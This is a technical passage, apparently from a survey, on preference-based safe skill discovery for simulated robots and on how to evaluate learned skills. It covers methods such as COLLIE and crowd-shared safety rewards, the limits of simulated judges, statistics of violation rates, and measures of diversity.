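*COLLIE* uses METRA's map φ instead of training a separate model, which could overfit to a few dozen judgements. The agent has to learn φ anyway, from large amounts of unlabelled experience. The map keeps consecutive states close together, and such states are usually about equally desirable, so COLLIE assumes that a state is about as desirable as its nearest labelled neighbours.

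People label each clip as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2), and every state in the clip receives that label. For a new state, COLLIE measures the distances d₀, d₁ and d₂ to the nearest bad, neutral and good states in latent space. The desirability weight is

w(s) = (e^−d₁ + 2e^−d₂) / (e^−d₀ + e^−d₁ + e^−d₂)

If the nearest bad, neutral and good states are at distances of 1, 3 and 4, the weight is about 0.2. Swapping the bad and good distances raises it to about 1.8. COLLIE multiplies METRA's reward by this weight, as DoDont does with its classifier's output. In a task where an ant had to avoid four holes, adding the weight instead lowered the score from 1,149 to 354. The score is the number of safe grid cells visited minus the number of unsafe ones.

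Most experiments used 40 labelled clips of 20 steps each, 800 labelled states in total. The main comparison gave DoDont and the method of Klemsdal and colleagues the same kind of sparse feedback instead of their usual expert examples.

| Ant task | METRA | DoDont, sparse labels | COLLIE | Hand-written weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the north | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Stay within a circle | −1,247 | −428 | 362 | 621 |
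| Avoid four holes | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |

COLLIE's clearest advantage was on the circle, where DoDont's score was negative. On the holes, plain METRA scored slightly higher than COLLIE because it visited more cells, both safe and unsafe. Only 75% of the cells METRA visited were safe, compared with 91% for COLLIE. The comparison did not include HaSD or SRSD, so it does not show whether COLLIE makes better use of a small amount of feedback than they do.

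With so few labels, it matters how the clips are chosen. COLLIE selects clips for labelling whose states are far from those that people have already labelled. Choosing clips at random instead reduced the score on the holes from 1,149 to 634. With 20 labels instead of 40, the score for staying in the north fell from 1,333 to 1,036, and its standard deviation across the five training runs rose from 129 to 592.

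*COLLIE* includes a theorem that bounds its error rate at slightly less than twice the lowest rate any classifier could achieve. The theorem assumes unlimited, independently drawn labels. Forty clips of consecutive states are far from that, so the experiments are better evidence.

### Safety criteria that a crowd shares

The methods so far treat all answers as if they came from one judge. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider people who want different things but object to the same dangers. One person may prefer a fast robot and another a slow one, while both want it to stay out of a restricted area. Their model of each person's reward is

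r(s,a,z) = r_user(s,a,z) + r_share(s,a)

Here z stands for the person's goals, and r_share is −K for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. If K is large enough, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one, and a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns to rank them the same way. In the proof, K must exceed twice the trajectory length times the largest personal reward per step. For a 50-step trajectory with personal rewards of up to 1, K must exceed 100, so one unsafe step outweighs any difference in personal reward. Real people, however, may tolerate a brief safety lapse when the robot otherwise does what they want.

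The single reward model also learns people's personal goals. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model ranks trajectories exactly as that group does. Adding the model's reward to a new task's reward can then steer the robot towards that group's goal.

This method therefore combines skills instead of rewards. An encoder network summarises a set of one person's comparisons as a latent variable, and a policy learns the behaviour that this person would prefer. Different values of the variable produce different skills, all of which should respect the shared safety criteria. A controller then learns a new task by choosing among the skills, with no safety signal of its own. The skills vary because people's goals differ, so the method needs no separate diversity reward.

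Across six simulated safety environments, the two versions of the skill-based method had, on average, 2% and 3% of the safety cost of an agent trained on the task reward alone. They earned 92% and 93% of the task reward achieved by a method that knew the true safety signal. Training on an equally weighted sum of the task reward and the learned reward gave 5% and 82% on the same two measures. When one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, the skill-based method's results hardly changed, while the weighted sum's got worse.

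Results varied around the average. On a task called Reach, one version had a cost of 17%, compared with 10% for the weighted sum. Randomly reversing some of the preferences also made the skills less safe but left the task reward largely unchanged, so a team that monitors only task performance would miss the decline in safety.

### What simulated judges leave out

Every main result above comes from simulated feedback, in which a program answers according to a known reward formula or rule. The table lists the budgets and baselines.

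| Method | Human judgements | Real or simulated | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDP | Comparisons, number not stated | Simulated | The same procedure without a region; its exploration method with and without a learned reward |
| HaSD | 1,280 comparisons in the circular room and 2,800 in SafetyGymnasium, by the listed settings | Simulated, plus a test based on 1,400 real comparisons | DIAYN, LSD, CDP and two versions of SMERL |
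| SRSD | 1,400 labels | Simulated, plus a test with 400 real labels | No pretraining, LSD, CIC, ComSD and HaSD |
| COLLIE | 40 labels, or 100 with camera images | Simulated, plus five runs with 40 real labels each | DIAYN, LSD, METRA, DoDont, the method of Klemsdal and colleagues, and a hand-written weight |
| Lin and Brown's method | Comparisons, no total in the main account of the data | Simulated | Task reward alone, weighted sums, safety-only comparisons and the true safety signal |

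A designer who had the formula could use it directly as a cost or weight. These experiments therefore test whether a method can recover a known preference, but they don't show whether it can discover one that nobody has written down. Lin and Brown even generated part of their data with agents trained on the true safety signal, which guaranteed plenty of safe behaviour to learn from.

The formula may also differ from the instruction it is meant to represent. In HaSD's circular room, the judge subtracts 1 for each step in a hazard and adds the agent's distance from the centre at every step. Other things being equal, a 25-step clip with three hazardous steps therefore scores higher than a safe one if the agent is on average more than 0.12 units farther out. A person told to prefer clips that avoid unsafe areas might choose the safe clip instead. The experiment measures alignment with the same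 formula, so the score cannot show this difference.

The tests with real people are small. Researchers familiar with the tasks supplied the judgements for HaSD and SRSD. For HaSD, they made 1,400 comparisons in an hour and used them to train a reward model, which served as the judge during skill discovery. The results were similar to those with the true formula but noisier. For SRSD, they gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes. These disagreed with the simulated judge's labels 30% of the time, partly because people often accepted paths that ended just outside a target, while the simulated judge rejected them. The resulting skills still looked similar to those learned from simulated labels. COLLIE scored 361 on the circle task with human labels and 362 with simulated ones.

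People took about 3 seconds per answer for both comparisons and labels, so the advantage of labels is what they convey, not speed. In all three tests, people saw drawings of the agent's path, which show where a robot went but not whether it slammed its feet down or strained a joint. The tests therefore provide no evidence that people can identify unsafe movement from clips.

Inconsistency in human judgements also weakens the learned reward. If judges choose one clip over another 99% of the time, the reward model learns total rewards for the two clips that differ by about 4.6, but if they do so only 73% of the time, the difference is about 1. An α chosen with a consistent simulated judge may therefore be too small for less consistent human judges, so the diversity reward would outweigh their objections more easily.

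### Hazards missing from the clips

People can object to a hazard only if it appears in the clips they are shown. If a fraction f of clips show the hazard and the algorithm selects N clips at random, the chance that none of the selected clips shows it is (1 − f)^N.

| Share of clips showing the hazard | 40 clips | 400 clips | 1,400 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 2% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 67% | 25% |
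| 1 in 10,000 | 99.6% | 96% | 87% |

A person sees two clips in each comparison, which doubles the number of clips seen per answer. But seeing a hazard once may not be enough, because one answer among hundreds has little influence on a reward model. A short clip can also end before the harm is visible, for example when a robot loses its balance on the last step but hasn't yet fallen.

The questions also stop early in training, which adds to the problem. On the listed schedules, the last question came within the first 15% of training for HaSD and at about 10% for SRSD in its main robot tests. The diversity reward continues to push skills into new states after that, and the learned model has to evaluate them without further human feedback.

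Selecting clips deliberately can make people more likely to see the behaviour that matters. COLLIE favours clips of unfamiliar states, so a person is more likely to see a strange accident than under random selection. SRSD instead discards clips that its predictor classifies as irrelevant and divides the questions among the wanted types. This raised the share of labels for wanted behaviour above 50% on all four robots, whereas random selection had given only 15% on one and 2% on another. Checking the clips that the predictor accepts makes sense because the agent gets the most reward from that behaviour. However, the sample can still miss a rare dangerous run among thousands of ordinary ones.

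A team can stage known hazards in a simulator, add clips of them to the questions for human raters, and save some questions for late in training. For damage that leaves no visible trace, such as that from an overheating motor, the team needs a sensor and an explicit cost function.

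## Evaluating the learned skills

A set of skills can finish training with a low average cost and a high diversity score even if the agent falls every time it uses one of them. The designer therefore has to freeze the policy and test each skill separately. The table lists five tests, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. A skill that fails on return or safety should not count towards diversity, because a distinctive way of falling would otherwise raise the score.

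| Test | Measure | Baseline | False comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Return of each skill | Mean and lowest task return over fresh episodes | An agent trained only on the task, and a robot that stands still | A good average or best score can hide a failing skill |
| 2. Violation rate of each skill | Share of episodes with at least one violation, with an upper confidence limit | The same algorithm without the constraint | A few clean episodes prove little |
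| 3. Diversity | Coverage, and distance to the nearest other skill | The same number of policies trained without a diversity reward | Trivial or unwanted differences can raise the score |
| 4. Safety in sequence | Violation rate at several switching rates and lengths | The rate expected from the skills' separate risks | Random sequences miss situations that a controller will create |
| 5. Downstream use | Return and total violations while a controller learns | Unconstrained skills, and safe learning from scratch | A good final return can hide accidents during learning |

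When there is no task reward, the first test can check whether each skill does what its z specifies, if z has a defined meaning. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* defines a skill as achieved only if its average features equal the target z. In practice the test needs a tolerance, which should be smaller than the gap between neighbouring targets, or one behaviour could count as several skills.

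### Why averages and best scores mislead

The appendix of the SMERL paper gives the task return of every skill from one training run. The table shows five Walker skills tested under pushes of increasing force, and its last two columns summarise each row.

| Force | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 894.2 | 854.6 | 793.8 | 853.5 | 856.3 | 850.5 | 894.2 |
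| 10 | 890.7 | 850.3 | 825.3 | 874.5 | 849.8 | 858.1 | 890.7 |
| 30 | 884.0 | 810.1 | 383.5 | 243.4 | 837.5 | 631.7 | 884.0 |
| 50 | 787.6 | 19.4 | 380.9 | 656.1 | 185.0 | 405.8 | 787.6 |
| 70 | 474.8 | 513.9 | 27.6 | 54.7 | 6.4 | 215.5 | 513.9 |
| 90 | 34.6 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 122.2 | 2.7 | 45.7 | 122.2 |

With a push of force 50, the best skill scores 787.6, only 12% less than it does without a push. Skill 2 scores 19.4, about what it normally scores in five steps, which suggests that it fell soon after the push. Reporting only the mean, 405.8, would hide both results.

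The best score describes what the robot can do after it has found the right skill. Kumar and colleagues select that skill by trying all five, so a real robot would also have to run skill 2 and skill 5, which scores 185.0. A designer who reports the best score should therefore also report the worst score and the number of violations during the search.

The highest of several noisy scores overestimates, on average, the true return of the skill that earned it. If five skills are equally good and their returns have a standard deviation of 30, the best of five episodes, one per skill, will exceed the true average by about 35 points on average. Kumar et al. and Zahavy et al. avoid this bias in their main results by testing the chosen skill again in new episodes. For its simulated damage tests, *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* reports both the highest return among all of URSA's skills, as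 an upper bound, and the result of a search limited to a few trials. The limited search better indicates what a damaged robot could achieve.

A skill's return without disturbances is a poor guide to how well it will cope with them. On Hopper, skill 1 has the highest undisturbed return, 663.9, but the lowest return at a force of 90, 191.0. Skill 3 has the lowest undisturbed return, 612.6, but scores 632.8 under the same force. On HalfCheetah, the best undisturbed skill is the second worst at a force of 300, although it remains the best at every obstacle height.

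Some of the variation may be chance. Walker's skill 2 scores 810.1 at a force of 30, 19.4 at 50 and 513.9 at 70, and one number per force is not enough to tell whether the robot copes better with a push of 70 than with one of 50. The designer should run each skill for several episodes per condition and report the spread as well as the mean.

The ranking of whole methods can also change with the size of the disturbance, so a test at only one size could favour either of two methods. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) compared SMERL with a simple sum of task and diversity rewards on a simulated ant with altered motors. SMERL led by more than 20% of the maximum score when the alteration was below 25%. Beyond 60%, the simple sum scored higher at first, but the two methods scored the same as the alteration increased further.

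Evaluations that report performance as a ratio to a baseline should also report the raw returns. Zahavy and colleagues report adaptation as such a ratio and warn that it can mislead when all methods perform about the same. If the baseline scores 5 out of a possible 1,000 and the diverse set scores 10, the ratio is 2 even though both have failed.

### How many clean episodes are enough

Researchers should measure the violation rate separately for each skill and each safety condition. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per state or per episode. If 99.97% of states are safe, as in SLIM's tests, up to 9% of 300-step episodes could still contain an unsafe state.

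Suppose that a skill breaks a safety condition in a fraction p of its episodes. If the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 300 clean episodes, the limit is about 1%. If those episodes came from ten skills with 30 each, the 1% applies only to the average across the skills, and the limit for each skill is 9.5%. The two limits are consistent because nine perfectly safe skills and a tenth that falls in 9.5% of its episodes would average just under 1%.

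To show with 95% confidence that a skill's violation rate is below 1%, the designer needs about 300 episodes without a violation, or 3,000 for all ten skills. That confidence applies to each skill separately. With 30 clean episodes per skill, the upper limit that holds for all ten at once with 95% confidence is about 16%. One violation in 300 episodes raises a skill's upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

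If z is continuous, the designer can test only a sample of skills, which adds another source of uncertainty. If 48 randomly chosen skills all prove safe after thorough testing, up to about 6% of the remaining skills could still be unsafe at the same level of confidence. These limits also apply only to the trained policy that was tested. Another training run may produce different skills, so a claim about the method requires testing several runs.

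The environment can make a method look safer than it is. *CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared DIAYN with an agent that received a constant reward of 1 per step, using a simulated hopper task that ended each episode when the robot lost its balance. The constant-reward agent achieved a higher task return than DIAYN because it could collect its reward for longer by staying upright. In a version of the task where every episode lasted 1,000 steps, both agents had returns near zero.

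A low fall rate is weak evidence that a constraint works if falling ends the episode. The designer should compare the skills with an agent trained on a constant reward under the same termination rule, then test the finished skills in episodes that continue after a fall.

### Three measures of diversity

Discriminator accuracy is the share of states from which the discriminator correctly guesses the skill. With five equally likely skills, random guessing gives 20%. The measure suits DIAYN, which trains skills to be recognisable, but Atanassov and colleagues point out that a large enough discriminator can tell skills apart by tiny differences. Five skills that differ only slightly in how one knee is bent could therefore score 100%. Laskin and colleagues make the related criticism that the objective draws z evenly from a list, which ensures diverse values of z but not diverse behaviours.

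The result also depends on what the discriminator can observe. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) gave a four-legged robot separate discriminators for its velocity, its orientation relative to gravity and its joint movements. This increased state coverage by 18.3% over the best version with a single discriminator. A single discriminator that observes only velocity does not directly reward the robot for varying its posture, and the discriminator's accuracy cannot show whether posture varies.

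State coverage measures how much of the state space the skills visit. The quadruped paper divided the range of each measurement into 50 bins, counted the share of bins visited and averaged the shares. This can exaggerate variety because it ignores combinations of measurements. If a robot's height and speed always rise together, it may visit all 50 bins for each and score 100%, while visiting only 50 of the 2,500 possible combinations, or 2%.

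For locomotion, researchers often count positions on the ground instead. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) drew 48 random values of z, ran each for a fixed number of steps and counted the grid cells visited. For the ant, it counted only cells within 30 units of the centre along each axis, because later tasks placed no goals farther away. Every method compared must use the same grid, number of skills and episode length. Halving the cell width, for example, quadruples the number of cells but only about doubles the number that a path crosses, so the same paths cover about half the fraction of cells they did before.

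A robot can get the same ground coverage by rolling as by running, and hazardous cells count towards coverage unless the designer excludes them. Distance-based rewards favour speed, so a robot can also get credit for cells where it cannot stop. Evaluators should therefore record speeds and test stopping as well as measuring coverage. Coverage can also be high when one skill wanders over most of the area and the others duplicate one another.

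Nearest-neighbour feature distance, which DOMiNO uses, reveals duplicate skills by comparing each skill with the one most like it. The designer should also measure the distance between repeated runs of the same skill. If two skills are 0.2 apart but repeated runs of either typically differ by 0.3, the difference between the skills may be noise.

Distances depend on the choice of features and their units. Recording a joint angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies that feature's differences by about 57, so that joint could dominate the score. On the standing task, Zahavy and colleagues compared DOMiNO's usual simulator features with learned features taken from a layer of the agent's neural network. They did 20 training runs with each type of feature.

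| Features used for measurement | Skills trained with simulator features | Skills trained with learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator features | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Learned features | 2.14 | 2.35 |

Skills trained with simulator features are 20% more diverse than skills trained with learned features when diversity is measured with simulator features, but 9% less diverse when it is measured with learned features. The score of the first set also rises from 1.21 to 2.14 when only the feature space changes, so scores from different feature spaces are not comparable. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that learned features are workable because both sets are similarly diverse in either space. To compare two methods fairly, a designer should choose the features before training and also measure diversity with features that neither method used.

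### Safety when skills run in sequence

Even a small risk adds up when a robot runs many skills. If each run carries an independent 1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 50 runs is

1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%

If a skill completes 30 episodes without a safety violation, its risk per run could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. At that risk, the chance of at least one violation in 50 runs is over 99%. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a risk of about 0.02% per run, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 runs without a violation. A large parallel simulation can complete them quickly, but a single robot would need more than ten days at one minute per run.

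Real runs are rarely independent. The risk is higher than the formula gives if one skill leaves the robot or an object in a bad position for the next, and it can be lower if all the violations come from one unusual starting position. The formula therefore provides a baseline, and the designer still has to test sequences of skills.

Kim and colleagues tested the skills SASD had learned in sequences that differed from those used in training. The safety rate stayed almost constant when they changed the number of steps per skill. When they made the sequences longer than the 300 steps used in training, the safety rate fell gradually but stayed above 90%.

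The paper defines the safety rate inconsistently, as "the ratio of unsafe episodes" and as an estimate of 1 minus the probability of failure. The second definition must be the intended one, since the rate rises as the safety limit becomes stricter. A rate of just over 90% therefore means that nearly one episode in ten contains a violation.

The share of safe episodes should fall gradually as episodes get longer, because there are more opportunities for a violation. If 98% of 300-step episodes are safe and the risk per step stays constant, about 96% of 600-step episodes and 90% of 1,500-step episodes would be safe. A faster decline would suggest that the skills leave the scene in increasingly dangerous states.

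Random sequences can still miss the combinations that a controller will choose. A more demanding test starts each skill from states where each of the other skills ended. Ten skills give 90 ordered pairs of different skills, so 30 episodes per pair would mean 2,700 in total. The designer can then examine the worst pairs and, if the controller allows it, rule out particular switches between skills.

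### Downstream use

The last test measures whether the skills help with a later task and whether they stay safe while a controller learns that task. HaSD's controller, for example, still entered hazards even though the skills it used mostly avoided them. The designer should count violations from the first episode of the controller's training, because accidents early in training can also damage a real robot.

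Laskin and colleagues use a common test of how useful learned skills are. After training without a task reward, the agent has 100,000 steps to learn a new task. It spends the first 4,000 steps trying different values of z, keeps the best one, then fine-tunes the policy. They ran this test on 12 tasks with 10 training runs each and reported the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the 120 results. Their method, CIC, scored 79% higher than the best earlier skill-discovery method.

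The interquartile mean prevents a few extreme runs from dominating a comparison of learning speed, but it is unsuitable for measuring safety. It leaves out the lowest 30 of the 120 results, so all 30 could fall to zero without changing the mean. A safety report should include every run and show the worst ones separately.

Fine-tuning changes the policy, so earlier violation rates no longer apply and the designer should repeat the safety tests. A controller that chooses among frozen skills leaves their behaviour unchanged, but it can still combine them in unsafe ways.

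### Using unsafe skills as training data

Unsafe skills can be useful for teaching another agent what to avoid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) used skill discovery to record examples for a safe-learning method. The method learns from these recordings which states are safe, then limits exploration to actions that it predicts will probably keep the agent safe. It needs recordings of the agent both reaching the goal and breaking the constraint.

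The task was to steer a simulated point around a block to a goal. Quessy and colleagues trained four skills for 4 million steps and collected 200 recordings, half successful and half showing collisions. They compared these with recordings from hand-written controllers and with a third set, in which a controller produced the collisions and an agent trained with a goal-based reward produced the successes.

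The agent trained on data from the hand-written controllers learned fastest early on. Agents trained on the other two datasets took longer to reach the goal reliably, probably because the recorded runs that reached the goal had trouble stopping there. After another 50 episodes, however, the agent trained on the discovered skills had a larger estimated safe region. Quessy and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety in its data and argue that this variety makes exploration safer.

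The evidence for safer exploration is a set of maps of the learned safe region. These maps do not show how often the agent violates safety constraints, and a larger estimated region could also mean that the agent mistakes unsafe states for safe ones. Counting collisions during the 50 episodes for each dataset would test safety directly.

Quessy and colleagues' results also show that too much diversity can make the data useless. When DIAYN learned 64 skills, none of them reached the goal. They therefore used a related method that adds a preference for states near the goal, and reduced the weights on its diversity terms. They had to add a penalty for hitting the block and a bonus for reaching the goal, so the learning was not wholly unsupervised. Even this method took too long to produce useful results with 16 or 64 skills.

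The method found no useful way to reach the goal in a reasonable time on a harder version of the task, where the agent controlled its acceleration instead of its velocity. An ordinary agent trained on distance to the goal did learn this version. Quessy and colleagues believe the larger range of possible movements produced too much diversity. For this use, a designer should check that the dataset contains enough successes as well as varied failures, whatever its diversity score.

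### Diagnosing common problems

| What the designer observes | Likely cause | Check to run |
|---|---|---|
| All skills perform well but look alike | The reference return is too high, or the diversity weight is too low | Record how often each skill meets the return threshold, then lower the threshold in a trial run |
| Discriminator accuracy is high but the robot barely moves | The discriminator relies on tiny differences | Measure coverage and compare skills with repeated runs of one skill |
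| Coverage is wide but the robot falls or overshoots | The diversity reward favours speed | Plot speeds and test whether each skill can stop |
| The average violation rate is low but accidents recur | One skill causes most of them | Calculate a rate and an upper limit for each skill |
| There are no violations and hardly any movement | The cost limit or penalty is too strict | Compare return and coverage with a robot that stands still, then relax the limit in simulation |
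| The best skill copes with a disturbance but trials cause damage | The search also runs failing skills | Report every skill's return and the violations during selection |
| Skills are safe alone but unsafe together | Training did not include the states that other skills leave behind | Start each skill from the end states of all the others |
| The robot stays upright in training but falls in longer tests | Ending episodes at a fall hid what the skills do afterwards, or the risk grows with time | Use fixed-length episodes and plot violations against time |
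| The desirability score is high but videos show unsafe movement | The classifier or foundation model accepts an unsafe posture | Ask people to label a fresh sample of high-scoring clips |
| A different feature space reverses the diversity ranking | Each method does best on the features it trained with | Measure both methods with features that neither used |
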